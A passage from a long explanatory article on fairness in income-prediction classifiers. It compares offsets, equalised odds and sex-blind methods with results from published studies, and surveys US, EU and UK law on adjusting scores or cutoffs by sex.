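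So the bank can equalise positive rates at one cutoff and keep its scores calibrated, but it has to discard information, and discard it differently for each sex. A loan officer can no longer tell a woman with a 90% chance of being a high earner from one with a 40% chance. Anyone who still has the original scores can also see that the pooled ones leave out information.

Reich and Vijaykumar applied their method to COMPAS and removed the difference in error rates between black and white defendants at a cutoff of 0.54, with calibrated scores. They also simulated a lender, using a US household survey to predict who could pay for rent, mortgage and utilities. Here they equalised only the true positive rates, between applicants with more and less education:

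| | True positive rate, more / less educated | False positive rate, more / less educated | Lender's loss | Mean squared error of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate scores | 79.5% / 66.1% | 34.1% / 25.5% | 0.517 | 0.072 |
| Adjusted, calibrated scores | 72.7% / 72.7% | 29.9% / 33.9% | 0.532 | 0.073 |

Adjusting the cutoffs without requiring calibration gave the same loss of 0.532, so keeping the scores calibrated cost this lender nothing extra.

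The method leaves precision unequal, as Chouldechova's equation requires, and makes some people's new scores depend partly on chance. It can also fail if the data predict the outcome poorly or the lender's cutoff is very high or very low. Within these limits, the reply is sound and shows that the theorems, while true, restrict less in practice.

### Equalising something other than positive rates

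*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* proposes two alternatives to equal positive rates. Equal opportunity requires the same true positive rate in each group, and equalised odds also requires the same false positive rate. A perfect predictor satisfies both, but it would have to make mistakes to equalise positive rates.

In the invented population, keeping the men's threshold at 0.5 and lowering the women's to 0.4 happens to come close to equalised odds. The true positive rates are then 54.5% for men and 56.1% for women, and the false positive rates are 6.9% and 6.6%. This loses four correct labels, half as many as Correction B. But the positive rates are 20% for men and 13.3% for women, a ratio of 67%, which would still fail the four-fifths rule.

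Offsets of a different size can also serve this goal. The same paper constructs an example in which a constant shift for each group equalises both error rates at every threshold. The shifted scores lose their calibration, as they do under Correction B. A bank can equalise positive rates without knowing anyone's income, but to equalise true positive rates it needs a sample in which it knows who the high earners are.

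In the credit-score data, the choice of target had a large effect on a lender's profit. The figures assume that a loan is worth making if the borrower has at least an 82% chance of not defaulting:

| Rule | Share of the maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for every group | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Equal positive rates | 69.8% |

Equalised odds costs the lender more than equal opportunity because it prevents the lender from using the scores' greater accuracy for white borrowers. Equalised odds may not be the more costly criterion when predicting income for men and women, since the groups, the outcome and the consequences of errors are different.

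Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, chose another target and tested it on the California records in ACSIncome, comparing men with women. They equalised precision and also the share of high earners among people without the label. Cutoffs alone usually can't achieve this, so their method assigns some labels partly at random. They trained a logistic regression on 100 different splits of the data, calibrated its scores for each sex, and averaged the results:

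| | Precision, men / women | High earners among the unlabelled, men / women | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 79.61% / 76.00% | 17.28% / 14.00% | 81.90% |
| Equal precision | 77.58% / 77.68% | 15.45% / 15.49% | 81.67% |

Accuracy fell by less than a quarter of a percentage point. Equal precision is a different goal from an offset's and moves the labels in the opposite direction, so this figure does not show how much accuracy an offset would lose. A group's base rate, its precision and the share of high earners among its unlabelled members together determine its positive rate. The averages in the table imply that men's positive rate rose by about three points and women's fell by about two and a half.

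The same relationship holds for any model that meets Benger and Ligett's target:

gap in positive rates = gap in base rates / (precision − share of high earners among the unlabelled)

The divisor is below 1 unless the model is perfect, so the gap in positive rates is larger than the gap in base rates. In the California results the divisor is about 0.62, so if men's base rate is 10 points higher than women's, their positive rate is about 16 points higher.

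## Can rates be equalised without using sex at the moment of decision?

An offset needs each person's sex at the moment of decision, and it treats people with identical records differently. Under Correction B, a woman who scores 0.4 gets the label and a man with the same score does not, even if they have the same schooling, occupation and hours. Many designers want to avoid such a rule, and some can't use one. Hou and Zhang (2024), in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, note that regulations or contracts can make a characteristic unavailable at decision time even when the training data include it. Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupled Classifiers for Group-Fair and Efficient Machine Learning*, note that some jurisdictions forbid different rules for different groups in certain tasks, such as hiring.

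Deleting the sex column leaves the rates almost unchanged. Designers who want equal rates from a sex-blind model therefore use sex during training but leave it out of the finished model. Some alter the training data, and others add a penalty or constraint that brings the positive rates for men and women closer together. Because the finished model doesn't use sex, two people whose records differ only in sex always get the same score.

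### Why separate thresholds are at least as accurate

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML’s impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, prove that sex-blind models of this kind can't be more accurate than the best sex-specific thresholds. Their argument compares two rules with the same positive rates:

1. Take any sex-blind rule and note the share of women and the share of men that it labels as high earners.
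2. Rank the women by their true probability of being high earners, and label the same share from the top. Do the same for the men. This amounts to one threshold for each sex.
3. If the blind rule labels different people, then for everyone it leaves out of the top group it must label someone of the same sex who ranks lower, because the numbers are equal.
4. Replacing a person with probability p by one with probability q loses 2(p − q) correct labels on average.

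In the invented population, giving the label to a woman who scores 0.3 instead of one who scores 0.4 results in 0.2 fewer correct classifications on average. The two rules are equally accurate only if they give the label to the same people.

The proof assumes the designer knows the true probabilities. If the scores are poor, separate thresholds could do worse than a well-trained blind model. Lipton and colleagues accept that small or unrepresentative samples can make the gain hard to achieve.

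### Hair length and hiring

A blind model can raise women's positive rate relative to men's only by favouring records that look like women's. Lipton and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation of 2,000 job applicants, about half of them women. The women average 5 years of work experience and the men 11. Past hiring depended only on experience, and the chance of being hired passed 50% at about 10 years. The data also include hair length, which played no part in hiring but averages about 17 cm for women and 8 cm for men.

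A model trained without correction relied on experience. It was 96% accurate on test records and hired women at 26% of the men's rate. A blind method published by Zafar and colleagues in 2017 raised the women's rate to 105% of the men's, but accuracy fell to 74%. The new model favoured long hair, so it rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience and hired several long-haired men whose experience alone would not have been enough.

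The fall of 22 percentage points in accuracy overstates the effect of not using sex. A rough calculation from the simulation's settings suggests that the best pair of separate thresholds for men and women would equalise the rates with about 80% accuracy. Most of the loss therefore comes from equalising rates between groups with very different experience, and about six points come from doing so without using sex. The harm to short-haired women comes entirely from the blind method, because separate thresholds would have hired the most experienced women first.

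### The admissions study

Few employers would record hair length, so Lipton and colleagues also used real records of about 9,000 applicants to a computer science master's programme at a large US university. The records included country of origin, research interests and test scores, and whether faculty reviewers had marked each applicant as above or below the bar for admission. Men and women had nearly equal admission rates. To imitate past discrimination, the researchers relabelled a quarter of the admitted women as rejected.

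Sex was hard to predict from the other columns. A model predicting it would rank a randomly chosen woman as more likely to be female than a randomly chosen man only 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The blind method relied on this weak signal. In the test half of the data, it withdrew admission from 43 applicants, including five women whose records resembled men's. Many of the applicants it newly admitted were men whose records resembled women's.

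Before any correction, women's admission rate was 71.4% of men's. The blind method raised the ratio to 77.6% and could not raise it further. At the same accuracy, separate thresholds did little better, reaching 78.3%, but they could raise the ratio to almost 100% with the loss of less than one more percentage point of accuracy.

### Results on Adult and four other datasets

Lipton and colleagues repeated the comparison on public data, including 32,561 records from Adult. The uncorrected model was 85% accurate and labelled 8% of women and 25% of men as high earners. The blind method labelled 7% and 24%, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's fell from 31% to 29%. Sex-specific thresholds raised the ratio to 52.9% at the same accuracy.

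The ratios in the table compare women with men in the first two rows and married with unmarried people in the other three. Accuracy is in brackets, and the last column shows the ratio that separate thresholds achieved at the blind method's accuracy.

| Outcome predicted | No correction | Blind method | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 (Adult) | 31% (85%) | 29% (85%) | 52.9% |
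| Credit card default | 88% (82%) | 85% (74%) | 100.0% |
| Customer subscribes | 82% (89%) | 102% (89%) | 100.3% |
| Employee leaves | 65% (87%) | 69% (86%) | 100.4% |
| Customer leaves | 49% (80%) | 84% (79%) | 100.2% |

Even with separate thresholds, the ratio on Adult was well short of equality and would still fail the four-fifths rule. Raising the ratio to 52.9% barely reduced accuracy, whereas Fish and colleagues lost three to four points when they equalised the rates completely.

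The blind method's failure on Adult is better explained by how it was trained than by its not using sex at the moment of decision. Its training limits the correlation between sex and the model's output instead of directly limiting the gap in positive rates, and Lohaus and colleagues found this kind of approximation unreliable. Lipton and colleagues themselves attribute the method's limits to its approximations, and it did equalise the rates on the subscription data.

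Chen and colleagues later did much better on Adult, nearly equalising positive rates without using sex at decision time. They limited the gap in positive rates to 10, 5 and 1 percentage points, and the gaps on 10,222 test records were below or close to those limits. Their method was also consistently more accurate than Zafar and colleagues' method at similar gaps.

### Estimating sex from the record

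Chen and colleagues train one model to predict income and another to predict sex from the remaining columns. They calculate each person's bias score from the predicted probability of being a woman, so the rule for changing labels can be applied without knowing anyone's sex.

For equal positive rates, this leads to the same kind of threshold as a formula from Xian and Zhao:

threshold = chance of being a man × men's threshold + chance of being a woman × women's threshold

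With Correction B's thresholds of 0.575 and 0.35, the formula gives:

| Chance of being a woman, judging by the record | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.575 |
| 10% | 0.553 |
| 33% | 0.500 |
| 50% | 0.463 |
| 90% | 0.373 |
| 100% | 0.350 |

A third of the invented population are women, so a record with a 33% chance of belonging to a woman gives no information about sex, and its threshold stays at 0.5. A woman whose record has a 90% chance of belonging to a man must score 0.553, almost as much as if she were a man. In Adult, a record with the value "wife" almost certainly belongs to a woman, whereas an unmarried woman's record is more ambiguous. If both had the same score, the correction would probably help the wife more.

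Correction B's two thresholds would not equalise the rates here, because some of the help goes to men and some women don't receive it. The designer has to move the thresholds further apart to compensate. If the records reveal little about sex, even a small reduction in the gap requires a large adjustment, which changes many labels for both sexes.

Hou and Zhang analyse this problem for equal true positive rates. If the rule can use sex, the adjustment stays below a fixed limit however small a gap between the sexes the designer permits. Without sex, the adjustment can in the worst case grow in inverse proportion to the permitted gap, so halving the gap can double the adjustment. The adjustment multiplies errors in predicting sex, so those errors matter more as it grows. Xian and Zhao construct an example with the same pattern for equal positive rates.

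The predictions of sex have to be calibrated, but they don't have to be right about each individual. Suppose 100 people have the same income score and each has a predicted 70% chance of being a woman. If 70 of them are women, the designer can count them as 70 women and 30 men and still calculate both positive rates correctly. Xian and Zhao prove that a blind rule can equalise the rates exactly if its predictions of sex are calibrated in this way at every combination of income score and predicted sex. In their experiments, which included Adult, models that used sex were generally more accurate and had wider gaps before correction. After correction, they usually came closer to equal rates than the blind models did.

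A blind rule can also miss its target by a wide margin in a single application. Hou and Zhang ran 100 simulations with a limit of 8 percentage points on the gap in true positive rates, using 1,000 records for training and another 1,000 for the correction. Chen and colleagues' method left an average gap of 8.2 points, but in about one run in twenty the gap was 15.7 points or more. Hou and Zhang's more cautious method reduced that 15.7-point figure to 9.1 but raised the error rate from 27.8% to 31.2%. A lender that sets its rule once might well accept the extra error to avoid a gap about twice as large as intended.

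### Does inferring sex differ from using it?

If the other columns reveal everybody's sex, the two approaches differ only in form. Lipton and colleagues point out that any rule that uses a person's record and sex can then be rewritten to work out the sex from the record, and it will give every person the same label. They argue that the rewritten rule should be no less suspect as disparate treatment than the original, though courts may disagree. The promise to treat people with identical records alike also has no effect between men and women in this case, because no man and woman have identical records.

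They consider such complete overlap unlikely. With partial overlap, the blind rule does guarantee that a man and a woman with the same record get the same label, which an offset can't. But it can give different labels to women with equal chances of being high earners because one of them has a more typically female record. An offset never does this. A designer can also set the offset so that no woman loses a label she had before, so a short-haired woman seems to have little reason to prefer the blind rule.

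A column's role in the model matters more than whether the model has a column called "sex". Weekly hours predict pay within each sex. In the hiring simulation, however, hair length predicted nothing about past hiring once experience was known, and the blind model used it only as a substitute for sex. Lipton and colleagues warn that blind methods give designers a reason to collect such columns, because anything that predicts sex makes the correction work better. For instance, a bank could narrow its gap by adding applicants' first names and still say that its model does not use sex.

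Leaving sex out of a model can also make its scores less accurate, because the same fact may predict different outcomes in the two groups. Dwork and colleagues give an extreme example in which a high value of one variable always goes with a positive outcome in the larger group and a negative outcome in the smaller one. The most accurate simple model that does not use group membership classifies everyone in the larger group correctly and everyone in the smaller group incorrectly. A separate model for each group would classify everyone correctly. Dwork and colleagues recommend using characteristics such as sex only where it is legal and ethical, and warn that separate models can also help a designer who wants to discriminate.

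Open use of sex is also easier to examine. A regulator can compare two thresholds and judge whether they differ too much. The strength of a penalty inside a training procedure is much harder to judge, and Lipton and colleagues add that the penalty distorts the scores until it is unclear what they estimate. The methods that predict sex separately avoid this distortion because they leave the income scores alone. But they also make the use of sex plain, because the bank calculates the chance that an applicant is a woman and uses that estimate to lower the applicant's threshold.

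A blind rule makes the most practical sense for a lender that does not know its applicants' sex. Such a lender can't apply an offset, so it can only use an estimate or make no correction. It still needs some records that include sex to train the model and to check whether the rates are equal.

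## Is it lawful to adjust scores by sex?

An employer, a bank and a welfare office could all apply Correction B to the same income model, but different laws would apply to each. US employers may not use sex-specific cutoffs for employment tests. US lenders may not take sex into account when they score applicants, except under an exemption for special programmes, which regulators narrowed in 2026. Public agencies can sometimes favour one sex but have to justify it in court. None of these rules stops a researcher from relabelling people in the Adult dataset, because those labels aren't used to make decisions about them.

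### US employers and the ban on adjusted test scores

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the main federal law against discrimination at work. In 1991 Congress added section 703(l) (42 U.S.C. 2000e-2(l)), which applies when employers choose people for jobs or promotions. It forbids them to "adjust the scores of, use different cutoff scores for, or otherwise alter" the results of "employment related tests" on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

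That wording covers both versions of the remedy, because an offset adjusts the scores and sex-specific thresholds are different cutoffs. Adding points to women's scores instead of subtracting them from men's would not change this, and the section contains no exception for good intentions.

The ban grew out of a dispute over the General Aptitude Test Battery, a set of tests that public employment offices used when referring jobseekers to employers. During the 1980s many state offices divided applicants into three groups (black, Hispanic and everyone else) and reported each person's percentile within their group. Employers saw the same score for two people at the 70th percentile of their own groups, even if one had a much higher raw score. This is the rank-matching method that equalises rates at every threshold, applied to race instead of sex.

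The Justice Department objected in 1986 that the practice was illegal. A National Research Council committee defended some form of score adjustment in *Fairness in Employment Testing* (1989). It found that the tests predicted job performance only modestly, so many people with low scores would have done the job well. Black and Hispanic applicants had lower average scores, so a single ranking would turn away a larger share of their capable workers. Similarly, in the invented population, the uncorrected model misses a larger share of high-earning women than of high-earning men. Congress still banned the practice in 1991, and included sex in the ban although the employment offices had grouped people by race and ethnicity.

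Courts have accepted different standards for men and women in physical tests. The FBI required male trainees to do at least 30 push-ups and female trainees 14, and Jay Bauer, who did 29, sued. In Bauer v. Lynch (2016), a federal appeals court set aside a ruling in his favour. It reasoned that because men and women differ physiologically, the two standards could represent the same level of fitness. That reasoning doesn't apply to an income model. A man and a woman with calibrated scores of 0.55 have the same chance of being high earners, so different cutoffs would hold them to different levels of what the employer wants to measure.

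It is less clear whether a predictive model is an "employment related test", a term Congress did not define. A model that scores a timed puzzle looks like a test in the ordinary sense, but one that predicts performance from a CV is a harder case because the applicant sits no test. Federal hiring guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations (2016) cover "tests and other selection procedures", which could imply that some selection procedures are not tests. But an employer that ranks applicants by a model's score and rejects everyone below a cutoff uses the model much as employers used the aptitude tests. Treating such a model as a test fits the purpose of the ban better, and an employer that relied on the narrower reading would be taking a considerable risk.

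That argument would not make an offset lawful even if it succeeded. Title VII also has a general ban on treating an individual worse because of sex, and the ban covers every selection method.

### Group averages and affirmative action

The Supreme Court applied the general ban strictly in City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart (1978). The department made women pay 14.84% more than men into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The Court accepted the statistics but held that an employer must treat workers as individuals, and many women do not live as long as the average man. So an employer could not defend an offset by showing that men and women have different base rates. Manhart also makes it risky to put sex into a hiring model just to improve its predictions.

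Affirmative action is the main exception. In Johnson v. Transportation Agency (1987), a California county agency promoted Diane Joyce to road dispatcher over Paul Johnson, partly because women held none of its 238 skilled craft jobs. Joyce had scored 73 at interview and Johnson 75. The Court upheld the decision because there was an obvious imbalance in a traditionally segregated kind of work, the agency's plan was moderate and gradual, and sex was only one of the factors considered. An offset is more rigid because it gives every woman the same advantage, whatever else is in her file.

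Congress passed the ban on score adjustment four years after Johnson. The same Act preserved affirmative action that is "in accordance with the law", without explaining how this fits with section 703(l). Judges have allowed some banding, which means treating close scores as equal. In a 2001 case about Chicago firefighters, a federal appeals court held that banding is lawful if it removes meaningless differences between scores, but not if an employer adopts it to make black candidates' lower scores look higher. A narrow band around a cutoff might be lawful. But Correction B in effect treats all scores from 0.35 up to 0.575 as tied, then gives the label to every woman in that range and to no man, which is much closer to what Congress banned.

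Fear of a lawsuit over unequal results does not justify favouring one group either. New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than black candidates. In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), the Court held that this was disparate treatment because the city had no strong basis in evidence for believing that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The Court added that if an employer can't rescore a test by race, it can't discard the test to get a different racial result. But employers may still consider how to design a test so that every group has a fair chance, as long as they do so before giving it. Defenders of sex-aware design rely heavily on that distinction.

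Men can bring these claims on the same terms as women. Some appeals courts required extra evidence from members of majority groups until the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement in Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services (2025). A man who scored 0.55 and lost a job under Correction B would have unusually good evidence, because the employer's own software would have passed a woman with the same score.

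### What an employer can change instead

Employers also have to avoid unjustified disparate impact. In Griggs v. Duke Power (1971), a power company required a diploma and test scores that excluded far more black workers than white ones. The U.S. Supreme Court held that such requirements are unlawful unless they relate to the job, even if the employer does not intend to discriminate.

According to the EEOC, the federal agency that enforces Title VII, a worker must first prove a substantial adverse impact, usually with statistics. The employer must then prove that the practice is related to the job and necessary to the business. If the employer proves this, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that would serve its needs with less impact.

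An employer can respond by dropping columns unrelated to the job, choosing a different model or moving the cutoff for everybody. Under the hiring guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations (2000), cutoffs should normally be reasonable and match the proficiency expected of the workforce, so an obvious change is to lower a cutoff that is higher than the job needs.

Using the same cutoff for both sexes may not help much, though. In the invented population, lowering it from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the rate ratio from 33% to 44%, but lowering it to 0.3 reduces the ratio to 40%, because so many men score 0.3. An employer whose gap comes mainly from the base rates may therefore have no lawful way to equalise the rates without changing the prediction target. It may not have to equalise them, however, because it can keep a practice that it can justify.

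### US lenders

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate on the basis of sex or marital status, among other characteristics, in any aspect of a credit transaction. Regulation B, which implements the Act, adds that a creditor "shall not take a prohibited basis into account" in any system for evaluating creditworthiness. It allows a statistically sound scoring system to use age, as long as the system does not count old age against an applicant, but it makes no similar exception for sex. A lender that subtracted points from men's scores would break the rule even if this made its predictions more accurate.

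The rule would also prevent a US lender that trained a model on the Adult dataset from using the columns for race, sex or marital status to judge its applicants. The values "husband" and "wife" reveal both sex and marital status. Regulation B also generally prevents lenders from asking about an applicant's sex. The main exceptions are mortgages, for which the government requires lenders to collect this information, and tests that lenders run on their own compliance. Many other lenders would have to guess applicants' sex, for instance from first names, to find out whether their approval rates differ by sex.

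Congress allowed lenders to favour disadvantaged groups through special purpose credit programs. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, explains in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* that these programs can extend credit to economically disadvantaged people or meet special social needs. Under the older version of Regulation B, a for-profit lender needed a written plan that identified the group. It also had to show that members of the group would probably be denied credit under its ordinary standards or get it on worse terms.

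A programme for women who score between 0.3 and 0.5 might have met those conditions, and in the invented population it would have had the same effect as Correction A. Correction B would have been much harder to defend, because the bank would also have refused 40 men who qualify under its ordinary standard.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, has closed most of this route. In November 2025 it proposed barring for-profit lenders from using sex, race, colour or national origin to decide who qualifies for such a programme. It published the final rule on 22 April 2026, and the rule took effect on 21 July. The law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* describes the rule as largely unchanged from the proposal. NCLC concludes that it practically eliminates for-profit lenders' ability to offer these programmes. The CFPB had already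 withdrawn its guidance on how to run them, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Revokes Lending Guidance for Disadvantaged Borrowers* (2026).

The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of development groups sued in federal court on 29 October 2026 to overturn the rule, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. It was the second suit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. The Act itself still provides for special purpose programmes but leaves the standards for for-profit lenders to the CFPB, so the outcome may depend largely on how far a regulator can narrow an exception that Congress wrote. Even a complete victory for the groups would restore only these programmes and would not permit a sex-based offset in ordinary credit scoring.

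### Public agencies

A welfare office or public university must also comply with the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. When a government treats men and women differently, courts apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires the difference in treatment to be substantially related to achieving an important purpose. In United States v. Virginia (1996), the Supreme Court said the justification must be "exceedingly persuasive". Courts apply a harder test, strict scrutiny, to distinctions by race.

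Group statistics on their own have been a weak defence for treating the sexes differently. Oklahoma used to let women buy low-alcohol beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. It cited figures showing that police had arrested 2% of men and 0.18% of women aged 18 to 20 for drunk driving. The Supreme Court struck the law down in Craig v. Boren (1976) because so weak a link between sex and drunk driving could not justify restricting all young men. The gap between men's and women's base rates in Adult is far larger, but an agency would still have to explain why it justifies a different rule for each sex.

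Courts are more likely to uphold a measure that compensates women for past discrimination. Congress once let women leave three more low-earning years out of their Social Security calculation than men of the same age could. In Califano v. Webster (1977), the Supreme Court upheld this formula because it directly compensated women for the lower pay that discrimination had caused. Webster is probably the closest precedent for a government offset. But it would not support an offset at a welfare office that pays benefits to predicted low earners, because that offset would work against women.

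The Court later narrowed this defence in Mississippi University for Women v. Hogan (1982), requiring evidence that the women who benefit actually suffer a disadvantage related to the rule. A federal appeals court applied a similar standard in Vitolo v. Guzman (2021). Congress had given restaurants owned by women priority for pandemic grants, and the court found too little evidence of discrimination against women in that industry. An agency using an offset would therefore need evidence about its own field, and the national pay gap might not be enough.

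Adding points automatically is also a legal weakness. The University of Michigan used to add 20 points, on a 150-point scale, to the admission scores of black, Hispanic and Native American applicants. In Gratz v. Bollinger (2003), the Supreme Court rejected this system partly because it gave everyone in those groups the same bonus without considering them individually. Gratz was a race case decided under strict scrutiny, so it does not settle what an agency may do by sex, but a sex offset also gives everyone in a group the same adjustment without considering them individually.

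Using sex to improve a prediction has met less resistance. Eric Loomis challenged a Wisconsin court's use of COMPAS at his sentencing, partly because the tool took his sex into account. The state's supreme court rejected this argument in 2016, reasoning that including sex made the predictions more accurate. The case is limited authority because Loomis brought a due process claim and not an equal protection claim. The court's reasoning also would not support an offset that equalises positive rates, because such an offset usually makes the labels less accurate.

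### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which set a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability as far as possible and directed federal agencies to make enforcing it a low priority. The CFPB's 2026 rule went further for credit by removing the "effects test", Regulation B's name for disparate impact. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the credit Act against some lenders, also stopped bringing disparate-impact claims.

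An executive order can't repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so workers can still sue their employers on this ground whatever the EEOC does. The credit Act is less explicit. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, considers it unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's interpretation.

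States can also impose their own rules. In September 2026, the Mortgage Bankers Association, a trade body for lenders, asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's disparate-impact rule. The association argues that the rule forces lenders towards race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). Its argument is strongest for a lender that has tried every neutral change and still has a large gap it can't justify. But disparate-impact law has traditionally required lenders to justify such a gap rather than close it.

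The change in federal policy removes one reason for a company to equalise its rates, but an offset can still be challenged as disparate treatment.

### State AI laws and the claim of false outputs

A 2024 Colorado law required companies to guard against "algorithmic discrimination" by AI systems that play a large part in decisions about jobs, loans and similar matters. The Colorado General Assembly (2024) excluded two practices from the definition: testing a system for discrimination, and widening a pool of applicants or customers to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. Neither exclusion plainly covers a lower cutoff for women who have already applied.

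Colorado's AI law never took effect. The AI company xAI sued on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case two weeks later. This was the department's first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department argued that Colorado violated equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional disparate impact and by exempting discrimination that advances diversity. One of its officials said such laws "force AI models to produce false results".

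Colorado replaced the law in May 2026. The new version drops the separate duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination and applies the state's existing discrimination laws to automated decisions (Arnold & Porter, *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough*, 2026). It also gives people notice and, after an adverse decision, the right to correct their data and ask for human review. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). The state's attorney general scheduled a 26 October hearing on the detailed rules (Mills, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, 2026).

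Other states have taken different approaches. Arnold & Porter report that Texas requires proof of intent in discrimination claims under its AI law. Connecticut does not let employers cite their use of an automated tool as a defence against discrimination claims, but its courts can treat anti-bias testing as a mitigating factor. Connecticut therefore encourages employers to measure their gaps but does not tell them to close those gaps with an offset.

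The FTC has meanwhile proposed a national policy based on the complaint about false results. In July 2026 it announced that companies may be deceiving consumers if they distort an AI system's outputs to serve undisclosed ideological aims. It also argued that federal law overrides state laws where the two conflict. As PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* describes the FTC's reasoning, a developer that fears liability for uneven results between groups may alter accurate outputs. On this reasoning, if the developer still markets the system as putting accuracy first, it deceives its customers even if it was trying to obey state law.

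Part of this argument applies to the income model. Correction B labels the 20 women who score 0.4 as high earners, although 12 of them are not. A vendor that sold those labels as its best estimate of who earns more than $50,000 would mislead the buyer. But a bank could keep the calibrated scores and disclose that it requires a score of 0.575 from men and 0.35 from women. That would very probably be illegal discrimination, but it would not misstate anyone's income. The FTC's theory allows for this difference, since clear disclosure can prevent deception under its proposal, as Arnold & Porter note in *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026).

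Two advocacy groups criticised the proposal. EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, argued that obeying a state law is not deceptive and that the FTC has no authority to override state laws. NCLC's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* rejects the idea that every attempt to correct bias makes a system less accurate. NCLC is right that some corrections don't reduce accuracy, but a highly accurate model does lose accuracy when it has to equalise positive rates on the Adult dataset.

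### The European Union and the United Kingdom

EU law also rejects group statistics as a reason to charge men and women different prices. A 2004 directive banned sex discrimination in the supply of goods and services but let countries exempt insurance premiums if reliable data showed that sex affected risk. The Belgian consumer association Test-Achats challenged this exemption, and the EU's Court of Justice struck it down in 2011. Since December 2012, insurers have not been allowed to charge a man more than a woman because of his sex, however well sex predicts claims.

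A Finnish tribunal applied similar principles to a credit score with something very like an offset. The lender, Svea Ekonomi, gave women more points than men because men had defaulted more often, and also gave points for age, mother tongue and place of residence. It refused credit to a man who would have received it if he had been a woman. In 2018 the tribunal found unlawful discrimination and ordered the company to stop, with a conditional fine of €100,000.

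EU countries may adopt positive action, meaning measures that make up for disadvantages linked to sex, but the Court of Justice has limited this narrowly in hiring. In Kalanke (1995), the Court rejected a rule in the German state of Bremen that automatically gave women priority over equally qualified men wherever women held fewer than half of the posts at that level. Two years later, in Marschall, it accepted a similar rule from North Rhine-Westphalia because that rule made an exception if reasons specific to a male candidate tipped the balance in his favour.

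Both of those cases concerned equally qualified candidates. An offset is closer to the Swedish rule that the Court also rejected in Abrahamsson (2000), which required a university to appoint a sufficiently qualified woman ahead of a better-qualified man unless the difference in their qualifications was very large. If an employer treats the score as its measure of merit, Correction B similarly favours a woman scoring 0.4 over a man scoring 0.55, with no exception for his individual circumstances.

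Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act of 2024 lets providers of high-risk AI systems process specially protected data if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. High-risk systems include most systems for hiring and for assessing people's creditworthiness. Providers must limit access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this permission to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them.

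A bank does not need special permission to process data about applicants' sex for bias testing, because the General Data Protection Regulation does not give sex the extra protection it gives to characteristics such as ethnicity, health and sexual orientation. The bank must still meet the regulation's ordinary conditions, such as having a lawful reason and collecting no more data than it needs. Whether it may then set different cutoffs for men and women is a matter for equality law.

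The United Kingdom has separate rules for hiring and for most other activities. In hiring, section 159 of the Equality Act 2010 lets an employer prefer a candidate from a disadvantaged or under-represented group only if that candidate is "as qualified as" the other. The employer must not have a policy of favouring the group, and its action must be proportionate. An offset would probably fail the tests on qualification and policy, because it favours people with lower scores and is a standing policy.

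Cheshire Police tried to get round the first condition by treating all 127 candidates who had passed an interview as equally qualified and giving preference to those from under-represented groups. Matthew Furlong, a white heterosexual man whom the force rejected, took it to an employment tribunal and won in 2019. The tribunal did not accept that so many candidates were equally qualified, which suggests that treating a wide band of model scores as tied would also fail in Britain.

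Section 158 gives a lender more freedom by permitting proportionate action to help people overcome a disadvantage connected with their sex, meet their different needs or increase their participation where it is disproportionately low. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court upheld a housing charity's policy of letting its homes almost entirely to Orthodox Jewish families, who faced severe housing problems. A bank with evidence that women struggle to get business credit could plausibly justify a loan scheme for them. It would find it harder to justify an offset that led it to refuse creditworthy men in order to make two percentages equal.

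### Testing with sex and deciding by sex

Much of the legal debate is about designers who use sex while they build or check a model but do not use it to judge applicants. The table separates the main practices under US law:

| Practice | Does the finished rule use the applicant's sex? | Legal risk for a private company |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring positive rates for men and women | No | Low, and sometimes a legal duty |
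| Choosing the sex-blind model with the smallest gap | No | Moderate, and probably lower if the model is equally accurate |
| Penalising the gap while training a sex-blind model | No | Disputed |
| Applying an offset or sex-specific thresholds | Yes | Very high in hiring and credit |

New York City requires the kind of measurement in the first row. Employers there who use automated hiring tools must have a yearly independent audit that compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. The city does not require them to equalise those rates.

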